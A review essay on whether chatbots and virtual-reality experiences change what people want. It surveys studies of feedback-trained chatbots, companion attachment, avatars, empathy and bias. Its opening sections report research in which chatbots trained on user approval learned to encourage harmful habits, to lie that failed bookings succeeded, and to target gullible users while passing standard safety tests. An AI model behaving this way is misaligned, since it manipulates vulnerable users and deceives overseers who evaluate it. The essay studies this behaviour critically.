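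Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve of frank replies 80 per cent of the time and of replies that encourage a bad habit 10 per cent of the time. The other two approve of frank replies 30 per cent of the time and encouraging ones 90 per cent of the time. A chatbot that is frank with everyone gets approval for 79 per cent of its replies, and one that encourages everyone's bad habits gets approval for about 12 per cent. A chatbot that can recognise the two unusual users and encourages only them gets 80.2 per cent. Training for approval therefore favours the third strategy, even though its tiny gain comes entirely from harming two people.

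In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn strategies like this through training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

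They used four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- When users told a therapist-like chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When a travel-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to do it.
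- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views however extreme they were.

The third result depends on simulated users enjoying the harmful activity and then giving the chatbot better ratings, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic.

In the first version of these experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave the rest appropriate advice. It still learned to target the 2 per cent when it was not told they were gullible, so it could use other differences between the users.

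The targeting also made the problem hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the chatbot's scores on these tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking experiment, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking.

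These results show what the chatbots learned, not whether anybody's preferences changed. Williams and colleagues measured only whether the simulated users in the third setting took a harmful action, and no real people took part. They argue that their simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority, since chatbots can learn through training to identify and target that minority. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that most people wouldn't reward such behaviour, but it is less convincing if the minority would also respond differently from the simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more so. Simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first reply, whereas real people became so only gradually. Researchers who rely on simulated users may therefore misjudge how easily a chatbot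 can win approval.

The chatbots became harmful without the long-term planning that made it worthwhile for some recommenders to change their users. Most of the training rewarded only one or two turns of conversation. When the researchers extended this to up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are old by 2026 standards. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a milder test, in which a model is repeatedly updated on feedback from simulated users. These users give only friendly feedback or express harmless preferences about how the model communicates, and they accept refusals without complaint. The paper's main claim is that a model can gradually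 become misaligned even when its training looks benign. If that holds for ordinary friendly feedback, removing the users who reward harm would not be enough to prevent the problem.

### What real users approve of

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has studied real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower the user: it could distort her beliefs about reality, replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values. For example, if Ruth asks whether her sister is a bad person and accepts the answer without thinking, the chatbot may have replaced her judgement.

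Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. The other two kinds were less common, though both exceeded 1 in 10,000. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. When they counted moderate cases too, they found at least one of the three kinds in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

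The researchers also looked for actual harm, as distinct from the potential for disempowerment. In 0.048 per cent of conversations they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, the closest of the three harms to a change in preferences. But they could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone whose values changed over months, or who regretted a message and never mentioned it to Claude.

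The rates are approximate. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is an undemanding standard because the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". The study covers only Claude, and other chatbots and their users may differ.

Sharma and colleagues next examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, presumably because people who have been misled usually don't know it. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's suggestions and seemed to regret it.

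These ratings only partly support the worry behind Williams and colleagues' simulations. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. They had also usually asked for what they got, such as a verdict on a partner or the exact words of a message. Some may have wanted to defer to Claude, and might still want to after thinking it over. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, which makes it hard to interpret the study's finding that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025.

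Anthropic does not train Claude on thumbs-up ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that disempower the user, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means the reward model gave little protection against disempowerment. The test only selected among existing replies, so it doesn't show what Claude would learn from long training on the same scores.

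### Liking a companion and wanting one

Kirk and colleagues tracked how people's responses to a chatbot changed over time. They distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can still crave the next bet after he has stopped enjoying gambling.

The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 adults in their survey to one of five versions of a chatbot, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All five used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. To vary how much each version encouraged a relationship with the user, the researchers added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations or subtracted it. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest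 was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

People preferred the relationship-seeking chatbots at first, but much of this preference faded. In the first session they rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen while ratings of the others had risen. If both trends had continued at the same rate, people would have rated the two equally after about 11 more sessions. A company that tested the chatbots in a single session would have picked the one that people still preferred a month later, but would have greatly overestimated how much they preferred it.

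The results for wanting were different. Over the month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots reported being about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with relationship-avoiding ones. This sadness increased in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. At the end of the study, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial interest. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

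Falling excitement and growing attachment are also normal in a friendship. But Kirk and colleagues argue that people in a good friendship come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood over the weeks, especially with the warmer chatbots. The warmer chatbots also had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing over the month, although they slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation.

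Attachment to the chatbot and interest in future companionship were highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the study's neutral version to the moderately warm one.

In the study, 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency. But they grouped people by whether each measure rose or fell, so some people whose feelings hardly changed will have landed in this group by chance. Comparing the chatbot versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. Together with the reported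 odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25 per cent of people showed it with the relationship-seeking versions and 21 per cent with the relationship-avoiding ones. Most people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with either version. The difference was larger when people also discussed personal matters, at about one extra person in 11.

The increase in interest in AI companionship is the best evidence from these studies that a chatbot can change what people want. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and asked about AI companionship in general, neither people's choice of chatbot nor a liking for that one product can explain the result. But people with a cold chatbot hadn't learned what an AI companion is like, while people with a warm one had spent a month finding out, and some of them may simply have discovered that it suited them. The researchers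 also asked the question as the daily conversations were ending, when participants were saddest about losing them, so the new interest may not have lasted.

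## How could a virtual environment change what someone wants?

A chatbot influences people mainly through words, while a virtual environment can also change where a person seems to be, what happens when she reaches for something, and how her own body looks to her. Extended reality (XR) includes virtual reality, augmented reality, and mixed reality. Augmented reality adds virtual objects to the user's view of the real world, and mixed reality fits them into it, so that a virtual cup can stand on a real table.

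### How a headset differs from a screen

Suppose Ruth puts on a headset and finds herself on a railway bridge. If she leans over the edge, her view changes just as it would on a real bridge. *A multidisciplinary approach to understanding the technology, opportunities, challenges, and implications* (Slater, Di Dalmazi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this match between movement and perception gives people the illusion of being there, known as presence or "place illusion".

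Plausibility is the further illusion that the events around her are really happening. It is stronger if other walkers step aside for her, if one of them smiles at her unprompted, and if the scene fits what she knows. For example, doctors in a virtual consulting room expect a working computer on the desk, and the illusion may break if there isn't one.

Embodiment is the sense that a virtual body is one's own. It arises when someone looks down and sees virtual hands moving exactly as their own do. Psychologists found a similar effect without computers. If an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time, the person may start to feel that the rubber hand is their own.

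Ruth knows all along that there is no bridge, but Slater and colleagues say that even when people know these sensations are illusions, they can't avoid them. They report an experiment in which 20 per cent of people sat down on a virtual chair without checking for a real one. They think labelling the chair as virtual would not be a good solution because it would undermine the sense of presence.

*Is It Real?* (2026), a mixed-reality experiment with 26 people, found that 23 of them walked around virtual obstacles, although only three thought the obstacles were real. Some of the other 20 had sensible reasons, such as that a virtual object might hide a real one. People also used virtual labels to choose between products, even when they knew the labels were virtual. Of the 22 people whose choices the labels influenced, 19 favoured the Nike logo. The participants presumably knew Nike before the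 experiment, so the logo may have influenced their choices by appealing to a preference they already had.

### Practice and first-hand experience

XR might change preferences by letting people practise things they would otherwise avoid. Someone afraid of heights can stand on a virtual bridge until the fear subsides. *Mind the Gap* (2020) cites reviews finding that the benefits of such therapy carry over into ordinary life. If Ruth had this therapy and then chose to walk across a real bridge instead of taking the bus, her automatic dispositions would have changed, which counts as a preference change in the broad sense. Stigler and Becker could reply that she always wanted the view and that therapy had made it easier to enjoy.

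Computer Weekly's *XR and the real world* describes how clothing companies have tried using virtual hikes to interest customers in activities they had considered too dangerous or expensive. A customer who buys boots afterwards may have acquired a taste for hiking, or may only have learned that she would enjoy it.

A virtual environment can also let people see the consequences of a decision. Instead of reading that a proposed dam would flood a valley, Ruth could stand in a virtual version of the valley as the water rose. Hirzle, Jiang and Hornbæk (2026) argue in *Experiencing Change* that technologies for changing behaviour have had limited success because they mostly provide information, whereas XR can provide experiences. But they also say it is unclear which features of XR make it effective. An experience usually contains information too, so if Ruth changed her mind, it would be hard to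 tell whether it was because she felt present in the valley or because she learned how deep the water would be.

The results for this second route are mixed. *Study: Immersive experiences may influence votes more than facts do* (Tassinari, 2025) describes a Swiss experiment suggesting that virtual reality can affect how people vote. By contrast, an opinion piece in the technology magazine MIXED describes a study in which virtual reality produced a stronger sense of presence and stronger positive emotions than other formats, but did not directly increase people's intentions to protect the environment or donate to causes. The researchers did find an indirect effect through how absorbed viewers became in the story, but this is weaker evidence because people who already care about the environment may find a story about it more absorbing. According to the same piece, a Finnish study altered how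 people perceived food without fundamentally changing their preferences.

### Taking on the character of an avatar

A virtual body might also change how a person sees herself. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people sometimes work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from their behaviour and situation. In 2007, Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson proposed that people make similar inferences from their avatars, the digital bodies that represent them. They called the resulting change in behaviour the Proteus effect, after the Greek god who could change his shape.

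In their first experiment, 32 students received avatars with either attractive or unattractive faces and looked at themselves in a virtual mirror. Each then met an assistant of the opposite sex, who could not see which face the student had and so could not treat the two groups differently. When the assistant asked them to come closer, students with attractive faces stopped 0.98 metres away on average, compared with 1.74 metres for the others. They also shared more pieces of information about themselves, an average of 7.2 compared with 5.4. With so few students, the true differences could be much smaller or larger.

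The second experiment gave 50 students avatars that were 10 centimetres taller than the assistant's, 10 centimetres shorter, or the same height. Each student and the assistant took turns proposing how to split a hypothetical $100, and if the other person refused, neither got anything. The second time students proposed a split, those with taller avatars proposed keeping about $61 and those with shorter ones about $52. When the assistant later offered them $25, 72 per cent of students with shorter avatars accepted, compared with 31 per cent of those with avatars of equal height and 38 per cent of those with taller ones.

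These differences in behaviour don't show that the tall students wanted money more. A student who feels imposing may expect the other person to accept a worse offer, just as one who feels attractive may expect a warmer welcome. In both experiments, different expectations would change how someone acted even if their preferences stayed the same.

Later research suggests the effect is real but moderate. A 2020 meta-analysis of 46 experiments by Rabindra Ratan and others estimated a correlation of roughly 0.22 to 0.26 between avatars' characteristics and people's behaviour or attitudes, about the same as the correlation between exposure and liking. If, for example, equal numbers of people were given tall and short avatars, the average person with a tall avatar would score higher on the measured behaviour or attitude than about 69% of those with a short one. An updated meta-analysis by David Beyea,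 Ratan and others found larger effects in virtual reality than on ordinary screens, as one would expect if embodiment matters.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *The proteus effect* (Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut, 2009) found that players with taller and more attractive avatars performed better in an online game. But players of such games usually choose their avatars, and the keenest players may choose differently, so the avatars may not have caused the better performance.

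### Self-perception or priming?

Researchers disagree about why avatars have this effect. In 2009, Jorge Peña, Jeffrey Hancock and Nicholas Merola proposed that avatars work by priming, in which seeing something brings related ideas to mind and those ideas influence behaviour. In one of their experiments, people with black-cloaked avatars expressed more aggressive intentions than people with white-cloaked ones. Priming could explain this even if people drew no conclusions about themselves from their avatars, because a black cloak may bring villains to mind whoever is wearing it.

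To compare self-perception and priming as explanations, Yee and Bailenson had some people control an avatar they saw in a virtual mirror, while others only watched a recording of one. Those who controlled the avatar changed their behaviour more. This favours self-perception, because both groups saw the same kind of image. But people may pay closer attention to a body that moves with their own, which could make priming stronger too.

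The dispute matters for preference change because how long an effect lasts may depend on which explanation is right. The effect of a primed idea should soon fade, but if Ruth concludes from a week as a mountaineer that she is adventurous, she might go on choosing adventurous things for much longer. Her belief about herself would have come from a setting in the software and could easily be false.

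In one experiment, students who acted as extraverts in a virtual classroom did not rate themselves as more extraverted afterwards, even when they had an audience. *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (Dolan, 2020), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes how Peña and Dillon Hill tested "identity shift", the idea that people come to resemble the character they present in public. They measured the personalities of 228 students, who returned about a week later to answer questions in the virtual classroom. Each student was randomly assigned to act as an extravert or an introvert, in front of virtual classmates or in an empty room.

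Peña and Hill registered the study in advance, so they could not drop an unwelcome result or change their predictions to fit it. The result counts against the idea that briefly playing a part in virtual reality is enough to change how people see themselves. It is weaker evidence against the Proteus effect, because the researchers varied how students behaved and not what their avatars looked like. They also measured personality ratings, which might stay the same even if behaviour changed. Peña thinks giving people feedback on their performance produces identity shift more reliably than just asking them to play a part.

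### Adapting to gaze and movement

In most of these experiments, everyone in the same group had much the same experience. An adaptive system would choose what to show each person next based on how they responded. Headsets have to track head movements to draw the scene correctly, and many also track the eyes. Slater and colleagues expect that shared virtual worlds will continuously track people's bodies, gaze and facial expressions, and record physiological signals.

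Suppose Ruth spends 20 minutes in a virtual shopping street. In the same time, a video platform might record ten choices of clip, while an eye tracker taking 60 readings a second would collect 72,000 readings. Most of these would be almost identical to the one before and add little information, but together they could show that she kept glancing at a red jacket she never picked up. The system could then put the jacket on a passer-by, move it closer to the door, or offer it to her when she seemed tired. If her interest grew a little each time, her gaze might show this long before she bought anything. With this early feedback, a system trained to raise sales could find a gradual way to change her taste more easily than a recommender that observes only clicks.

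Researchers have demonstrated some of the inferences such a system would need. In 2020, Mark Miller, Bailenson and others showed that software could identify 95 per cent of 511 people from less than five minutes of data on their movements in virtual reality. Identifying someone doesn't show what she wants, but gaze can reveal something about preferences. In a 2003 experiment by Shinsuke Shimojo and others, people choosing the more attractive of two faces on a screen looked more and more at the one they were about to choose.

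Shimojo's group also tested whether gaze could influence the choice. They showed two faces alternately, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300, so people looked at the first for longer. After several repetitions, people chose that face about 59 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A system that could direct Ruth's gaze might therefore affect her choices slightly. But this experiment used an ordinary screen and a fixed schedule, and measured the choice immediately. *Is It Real?* demonstrates influence in mixed reality, but its virtual objects did not adapt to each person's gaze either.

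The larger claims about adaptive XR are forecasts. In *Identifying manipulative advertising techniques in XR through scenario construction*, Mhaidli and Schaub (2021) imagined how advertising might develop and identified five ways it could manipulate people, including detecting when they are vulnerable and tailoring emotional appeals to them. In *Implications of XR on Privacy, Security and Behaviour*, Abraham, Saeghe and colleagues held focus groups with 13 experts, who raised similar concerns about headsets' sensors. Slater and colleagues warn that a system could show two people different versions of the same event, so that one sees an embrace and the other a fight. These concerns are reasonable, since the sensors exist and companies have an incentive to use them. But none of these researchers measured whether an adaptive environment changed anyone's preferences.

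Better sensors would not remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because gaze and heart rate also fit more than one account of what a person wants. Ruth might stare at the jacket because she finds it hideous. If the system then showed her more red jackets, she would look at those too, and it might wrongly infer that she was coming to like them.

### The argument for spillover

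Spillover occurs when experience in a virtual environment changes someone's preferences or behaviour outside it. Matija Franklin applied the term to extended reality (XR) in a three-page 2022 paper, *Virtual Spillover of preferences and behavior from extended reality*, which *Deceived by Immersion* (2025) cites in its review of research on deceptive design. People's preferences depend partly on what they do and experience, and people respond to virtual experiences in many of the same ways as to real ones. In theory, then, a preference that someone forms in XR should be able to affect their choices elsewhere.

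Slater and colleagues make a similar argument about attitudes. Suppose a character in a virtual world appears to belong to a particular ethnic group and is rude to Ruth. The character is entirely artificial, and somebody designed the encounter to offend her. Slater and colleagues think it "highly likely" that this would affect how she treats real members of the group, even if she knew the encounter was fake. They did not test this prediction.

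The argument is weakest in the step from the virtual setting to the real one. People often keep the two apart. Someone who drives recklessly in a racing game may drive carefully to work because she knows a real crash would hurt. Spillover seems more likely when the two settings are alike and the same choice makes sense in both. *How Do Shoppers Behave in Extended Realities*, a qualitative study based on more than 67 hours of video, found that shoppers brought habits from physical shops into extended reality and also developed new ones there. If they treat a virtual shop as an extension of a real one, they may carry some of the new habits back to physical shops, though the study does not show that they do.

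A virtual experience can also change later behaviour without changing what someone wants. Computer Weekly reports that the footballer Alex Iwobi believes moves from video games influence how professionals play, which would be a transfer of skill. *Beyond Being Real* (2022) describes a study that displaced people's virtual eyes from the position of their real ones. After they took off their headsets, they had trouble pointing accurately at a target, which is a change in coordination. Evidence that a virtual experience changes later behaviour, such as the augmented-reality research described in Stanford News' *New Stanford research examines how augmented reality affects people's behavior* (2019), therefore supports the argument about preferences only if researchers can rule out changes in skill, coordination and belief.

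## Do the effects of virtual reality last after the headset comes off?

Several experiments have found that people behave differently after a virtual experience. Most of them measured behaviour within minutes, when people could still be thinking about the scene, and only a few followed people for weeks. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from treating phobias, where patients already want to change. Researchers have rarely tested whether a virtual experience gave someone a new preference that lasted.

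### Minutes later

*Virtual Superheroes* (Rosenberg, Baughman and Bailenson, 2013) tested whether a virtual superpower makes people more helpful. Thirty students flew over a virtual city like Superman, steering with their arms, and another 30 crossed it as passengers in a helicopter. Some in each group had to find a lost diabetic child who needed insulin, while the others toured the city. Afterwards the experimenter knocked over a cup of 15 pens, as if by accident, and waited five seconds before starting to pick them up.

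The flyers began to help after about 2 seconds on average, and the passengers after about 6. Whether a student had flown accounted for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in how quickly they helped. Flyers also picked up more pens, an average of 13.6 compared with 11.5 for passengers. Searching for the child made no significant difference, so being able to fly seems to have mattered more than using that power to do good.

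These averages depend heavily on six helicopter passengers who did not help at all. If those six picked up no pens, the other 24 passengers must have averaged about 14.4, slightly more than the flyers. The researchers also assigned students to groups in a fixed rotation instead of at random, and did not ensure that the experimenter was unaware of each student's group. An experimenter who expected flyers to help might have fumbled in a way that invited more help from them.

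Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that flying brought superheroes to mind, and that this prompted the students to help. If so, the headset may have been unnecessary. In *Heroic Helping* (2018), Van Tongeren, Hibbard and colleagues showed 123 people a poster of either a superhero or a bicycle, and those who saw the superhero gave an experimenter more help with a tedious task. Thinking of superheroes could make someone more helpful for a few minutes without changing how much she cares about helping. In the flying experiment, the two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about their willingness to help, although Rosenberg and colleagues think such questionnaires often miss effects that show up in behaviour.

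In *Social interaction in augmented reality*, Miller, Jun and colleagues (2019) had 56 people watch a virtual person walk across a real room, sit on one of two real chairs and talk for 41 seconds. The researchers then asked them to take a seat. All 27 people who kept their headsets on chose the other chair. Of the 29 who took their headsets off first, 21 (72 per cent) also chose the other chair, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If some of these 29 people were avoiding the virtual person's chair and the rest picked at random, about 45 per cent were avoiding it, though with so few participants the true figure could be much lower or higher.

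Bailenson told Stanford News that the virtual content "appears to linger after the goggles are taken off". But the participants chose a seat almost immediately, and some may have felt that the virtual person was still there, though no longer visible. Their choice would then reflect politeness towards him rather than a change in their seating preferences.

Two other experiments came closer to measuring preferences. In 2011, Hal Hershfield, Bailenson and others used avatars to show people what they might look like in old age. In one test, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between several uses. Those who had seen their older selves put about $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 for those who had seen themselves at their present age. Patience with money is a preference, but the money was imaginary and people divided it shortly after seeing the avatars, so the test does not show whether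 they saved more of their wages the following month.

In 2014, Sun Joo Ahn, Bailenson and Dooyeon Park had people cut down a virtual tree. When the experimenter then spilled some water, these participants used about 20 per cent fewer paper napkins to mop it up than people who had only read about felling a tree. The test measured actual paper use, and the spill disguised its purpose. But the experience was still fresh in their minds, so the result does not show how much paper they would have used at home.

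### Days later

Ahn, Bailenson and Park also checked whether the effects lasted a week. They compared people who cut down the tree in virtual reality with others who imagined doing it or watched a video, according to *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018). The virtual reality group reported stronger intentions to protect the environment and a stronger belief that their own actions mattered. These differences remained after a week, while the effects of the video and of imagining had weakened. However, the researchers counted napkins only on the day of the experiment and relied on self-reports a week later.

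In a similar experiment, the effect didn't last as long. People who took on the virtual body of an animal, such as a cow on its way to slaughter or a coral in an acidifying ocean, felt more connected to nature than people who watched a video. According to Herrera and colleagues, this difference had faded a week later.

In 2009, Jesse Fox and Bailenson showed people a virtual figure that looked like them, either running or standing around. Those who saw it running reported more exercise over the next 24 hours than those who saw it standing. They may have come to want to exercise more, or the experiment may have reminded them to go for a run they had already been meaning to take.

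### Weeks and months later

Herrera and colleagues followed 117 people for eight weeks after a 15-minute story about becoming homeless. In the story, the participant loses a job and then a home, lives in a car until the police impound it, and spends the night on a bus. About half the participants experienced this in virtual reality, while the rest read it and imagined it was happening to them. The table gives each group's average attitude towards homeless people on a nine-point scale, where higher scores are more favourable.

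| Time since the experience | Virtual reality | Written story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 6.39 | 0.17 |
| 2 weeks | 6.54 | 5.98 | 0.56 |
| 4 weeks | 6.40 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| 8 weeks | 6.35 | 6.07 | 0.28 |

The two groups' attitudes followed significantly different paths over the eight weeks, and Herrera and colleagues conclude that virtual reality had the longer-lasting effect. But the difference halved between the second week and the eighth, and with so few people, a difference of 0.28 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also reported no measure of these attitudes from before the experiences, and the eight-week study had no group that did neither, so we can't tell whether virtual reality improved attitudes or the written story made them worse. The second possibility is plausible, because Herrera and colleagues mention an experiment in which people listened to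 distracting sounds for 15 minutes to simulate schizophrenia and came away with worse attitudes towards people who have it.

The clearest difference in behaviour appeared straight after the experience. The researchers asked participants to sign a petition for affordable housing and reminded them that the proposal would raise their taxes. In the virtual-reality group, 82 per cent signed, compared with 61 per cent of those who had read the story. The two groups offered to donate similar amounts of their payment to a homeless shelter. Two weeks later, the virtual-reality group used words such as "we" and "our" more often in letters to elected officials. By eight weeks, the groups' letters to a friend did not differ significantly in any of the seven language features the researchers measured.

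Herrera and colleagues ran a second study, with 439 people, that added two groups. One went through the story on an ordinary computer, and the other read a fact sheet about local homelessness. All measurements were taken immediately afterward. In the virtual-reality group, 85 per cent signed the petition, compared with 75 per cent of those who read the fact sheet, 66 per cent of those who used the computer and 63 per cent of those who read the story. The difference between virtual reality and the fact sheet was not statistically significant. The written story, the only comparison in the eight-week study, may therefore have been a weak one. People who read the fact sheet also reported less empathy than the other three groups, yet they signed more often than those who read the story or used the computer, so empathy alone can't explain who signed.

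A 2021 meta-analysis by Martingano, Herrera and Konrath pooled 43 studies of virtual reality and empathy, with 5,644 participants. Virtual reality increased people's compassionate feelings, but no more than cheaper methods such as reading about others and imagining their experiences. The effect may also be limited to the person whose life is simulated. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (2018), van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues divided 180 people between three virtual experiences: a day in the life of their supposed partner in a set of games, a day in someone else's life, and a neutral activity. People were more inclined to take their partner's perspective afterwards only if they had seen a day in that partner's life.

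Therapy for phobias has produced larger and more durable effects. In one trial that Hirzle and colleagues describe, 90 per cent of people treated with virtual flights for a fear of flying could fly three months later, compared with 10 per cent of those who had only imagined flights. In another, people with a fear of spiders practised with augmented-reality spiders and had improved further a month after treatment.

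In 2015, Nexhmedin Morina and others pooled 14 trials of virtual-reality therapy that tested patients on real behaviour, such as approaching a live spider. Treated patients did better than people on a waiting list by about 1.4 standard deviations, and about as well as patients who had practised with the real objects or situations they feared. This is strong evidence that a virtual experience can change what people do in the real world.

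Attempts to discourage risky behaviour have had mixed results. Hirzle and colleagues describe a study in which people crossed a virtual road while texting. Two weeks later, they said they had become less distracted when crossing real roads. In another study, people tried driving with simulated blurred vision and other effects of alcohol or drugs. Over the next three months, they reported driving under the influence as often as people who had not tried the simulation. Both studies relied on people's own reports.

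### Does a Black virtual body make White people less biased?

Psychologists have put White people into Black virtual bodies to see whether this reduces racial bias, and the results conflict. Most of the experiments use the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and White faces share one with pleasant words. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score that indicates bias against Black people. Suppose Ruth averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 800 in the second, and her response times have a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds. Her score is 100 ÷ 250 = 0.4.

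In 2013, Tabitha Peck, Mel Slater and others found that White participants' implicit racial bias scores fell after they had spent time in a Black virtual body. In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016) tested whether this reduction lasted. Across two experiments, 90 women followed a virtual Tai Chi teacher while in either a Black or a White virtual body. Implicit bias fell more in the women with Black virtual bodies, and the difference lasted at least a week.

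Other experiments found no reduction. *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* (2017) reports that participants felt strongly that the virtual body was their own, whatever its colour, but having a Black one did not change their test scores. It did seem to affect their behaviour in the virtual world, where they imitated the movements of characters who shared their virtual skin colour more than those of other characters. By that measure, White people in Black virtual bodies treated Black characters as their own group. But they still had the virtual bodies at the time, so this is not evidence about what they did later.

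Two experiments found an increase in implicit bias instead. In 2009, Victoria Groom, Bailenson and Clifford Nass found that people who had Black avatars in a virtual job interview showed more implicit bias afterwards than those who had White ones. In *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias* (2020), Banakou, Beacco and colleagues also found more bias among White people in a Black body when the virtual scene was unpleasant. Slater worked on this experiment too, so the conflict is not simply between rival laboratories.

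One explanation for a reduction in bias is that people who feel a Black body is their own start to associate being Black with themselves, and most people like themselves. But if this were enough, the 2017 experiment should have found a reduction, since its participants strongly felt the body was theirs. Banakou and colleagues' 2020 result suggests another explanation, that people associate the body with whatever happens while they have it. A calm Tai Chi lesson would then reduce bias, and a hostile crowd or a stressful interview would increase it. This fits most of the results, but researchers proposed it after seeing some of them. Small experiments with a noisy test would also produce conflicting results by chance.

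The same person's test score can vary a lot from one day to the next, and the correlation between scores on two occasions is only about 0.5. It is also unclear what a change in the score means. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (2023) explains that researchers care about implicit bias because it can affect behaviour even when a person denies being biased. But a fast response may also reflect knowledge of a stereotype that the person rejects. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and others pooled 492 studies of ways to change implicit measures, with more than 87,000 participants. The measures could change, usually slightly, but this did not lead to corresponding changes in behaviour.

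Lasting changes are also unusual. In 2016, Calvin Lai and others tested nine brief exercises, none of them in virtual reality, on more than 6,000 people. All nine reduced implicit bias immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. A virtual body may have a stronger effect than a brief exercise, but Banakou and colleagues' one-week result would need a much larger replication to be convincing. Even a successful replication would not show that participants had become fairer to Black people. That would require measuring behavior, such as whom they chose to hire or sit beside.

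### Food choice

Food seems a good subject for research on preferences, since people choose what to eat several times a day and researchers can record what they pick. But few virtual-reality studies of food have so far found a direct change in what people choose. Hirzle and colleagues describe a virtual supermarket that displayed messages about the environmental impact of products, but the messages did not directly lead to more sustainable purchases afterwards. In another experiment, people cooked a virtual meal while the landscape around them changed according to the ingredients they used. Afterwards, they had stronger intentions to eat less meat, but they may not have acted on them.

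A third experiment let people experience the consequences of unhealthy snacking. The experience made those consequences seem more serious, and how serious they seemed was linked to how much people snacked. Hirzle and colleagues did not count this as evidence that the experience worked, because an indirect link doesn't show that the group as a whole snacked less.

*Learning eco-friendly food choice using extended reality* (Dobricki, Rihs and Shahmoradi, 2025) tested a task in which choosing food with a large carbon footprint damaged the player's surroundings. Children learned to solve it faster in virtual reality than on an ordinary computer, and teachers thought the virtual-reality version would be more useful in class. The researchers did not measure what the children ate afterwards.

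### How often researchers measure lasting behaviour

Hirzle and colleagues searched four databases for research on changing behaviour with XR and found 53 papers that met their criteria, published between 2002 and 2025. About half measured what people did outside XR, and only nine followed up with participants, between two weeks and three months later.

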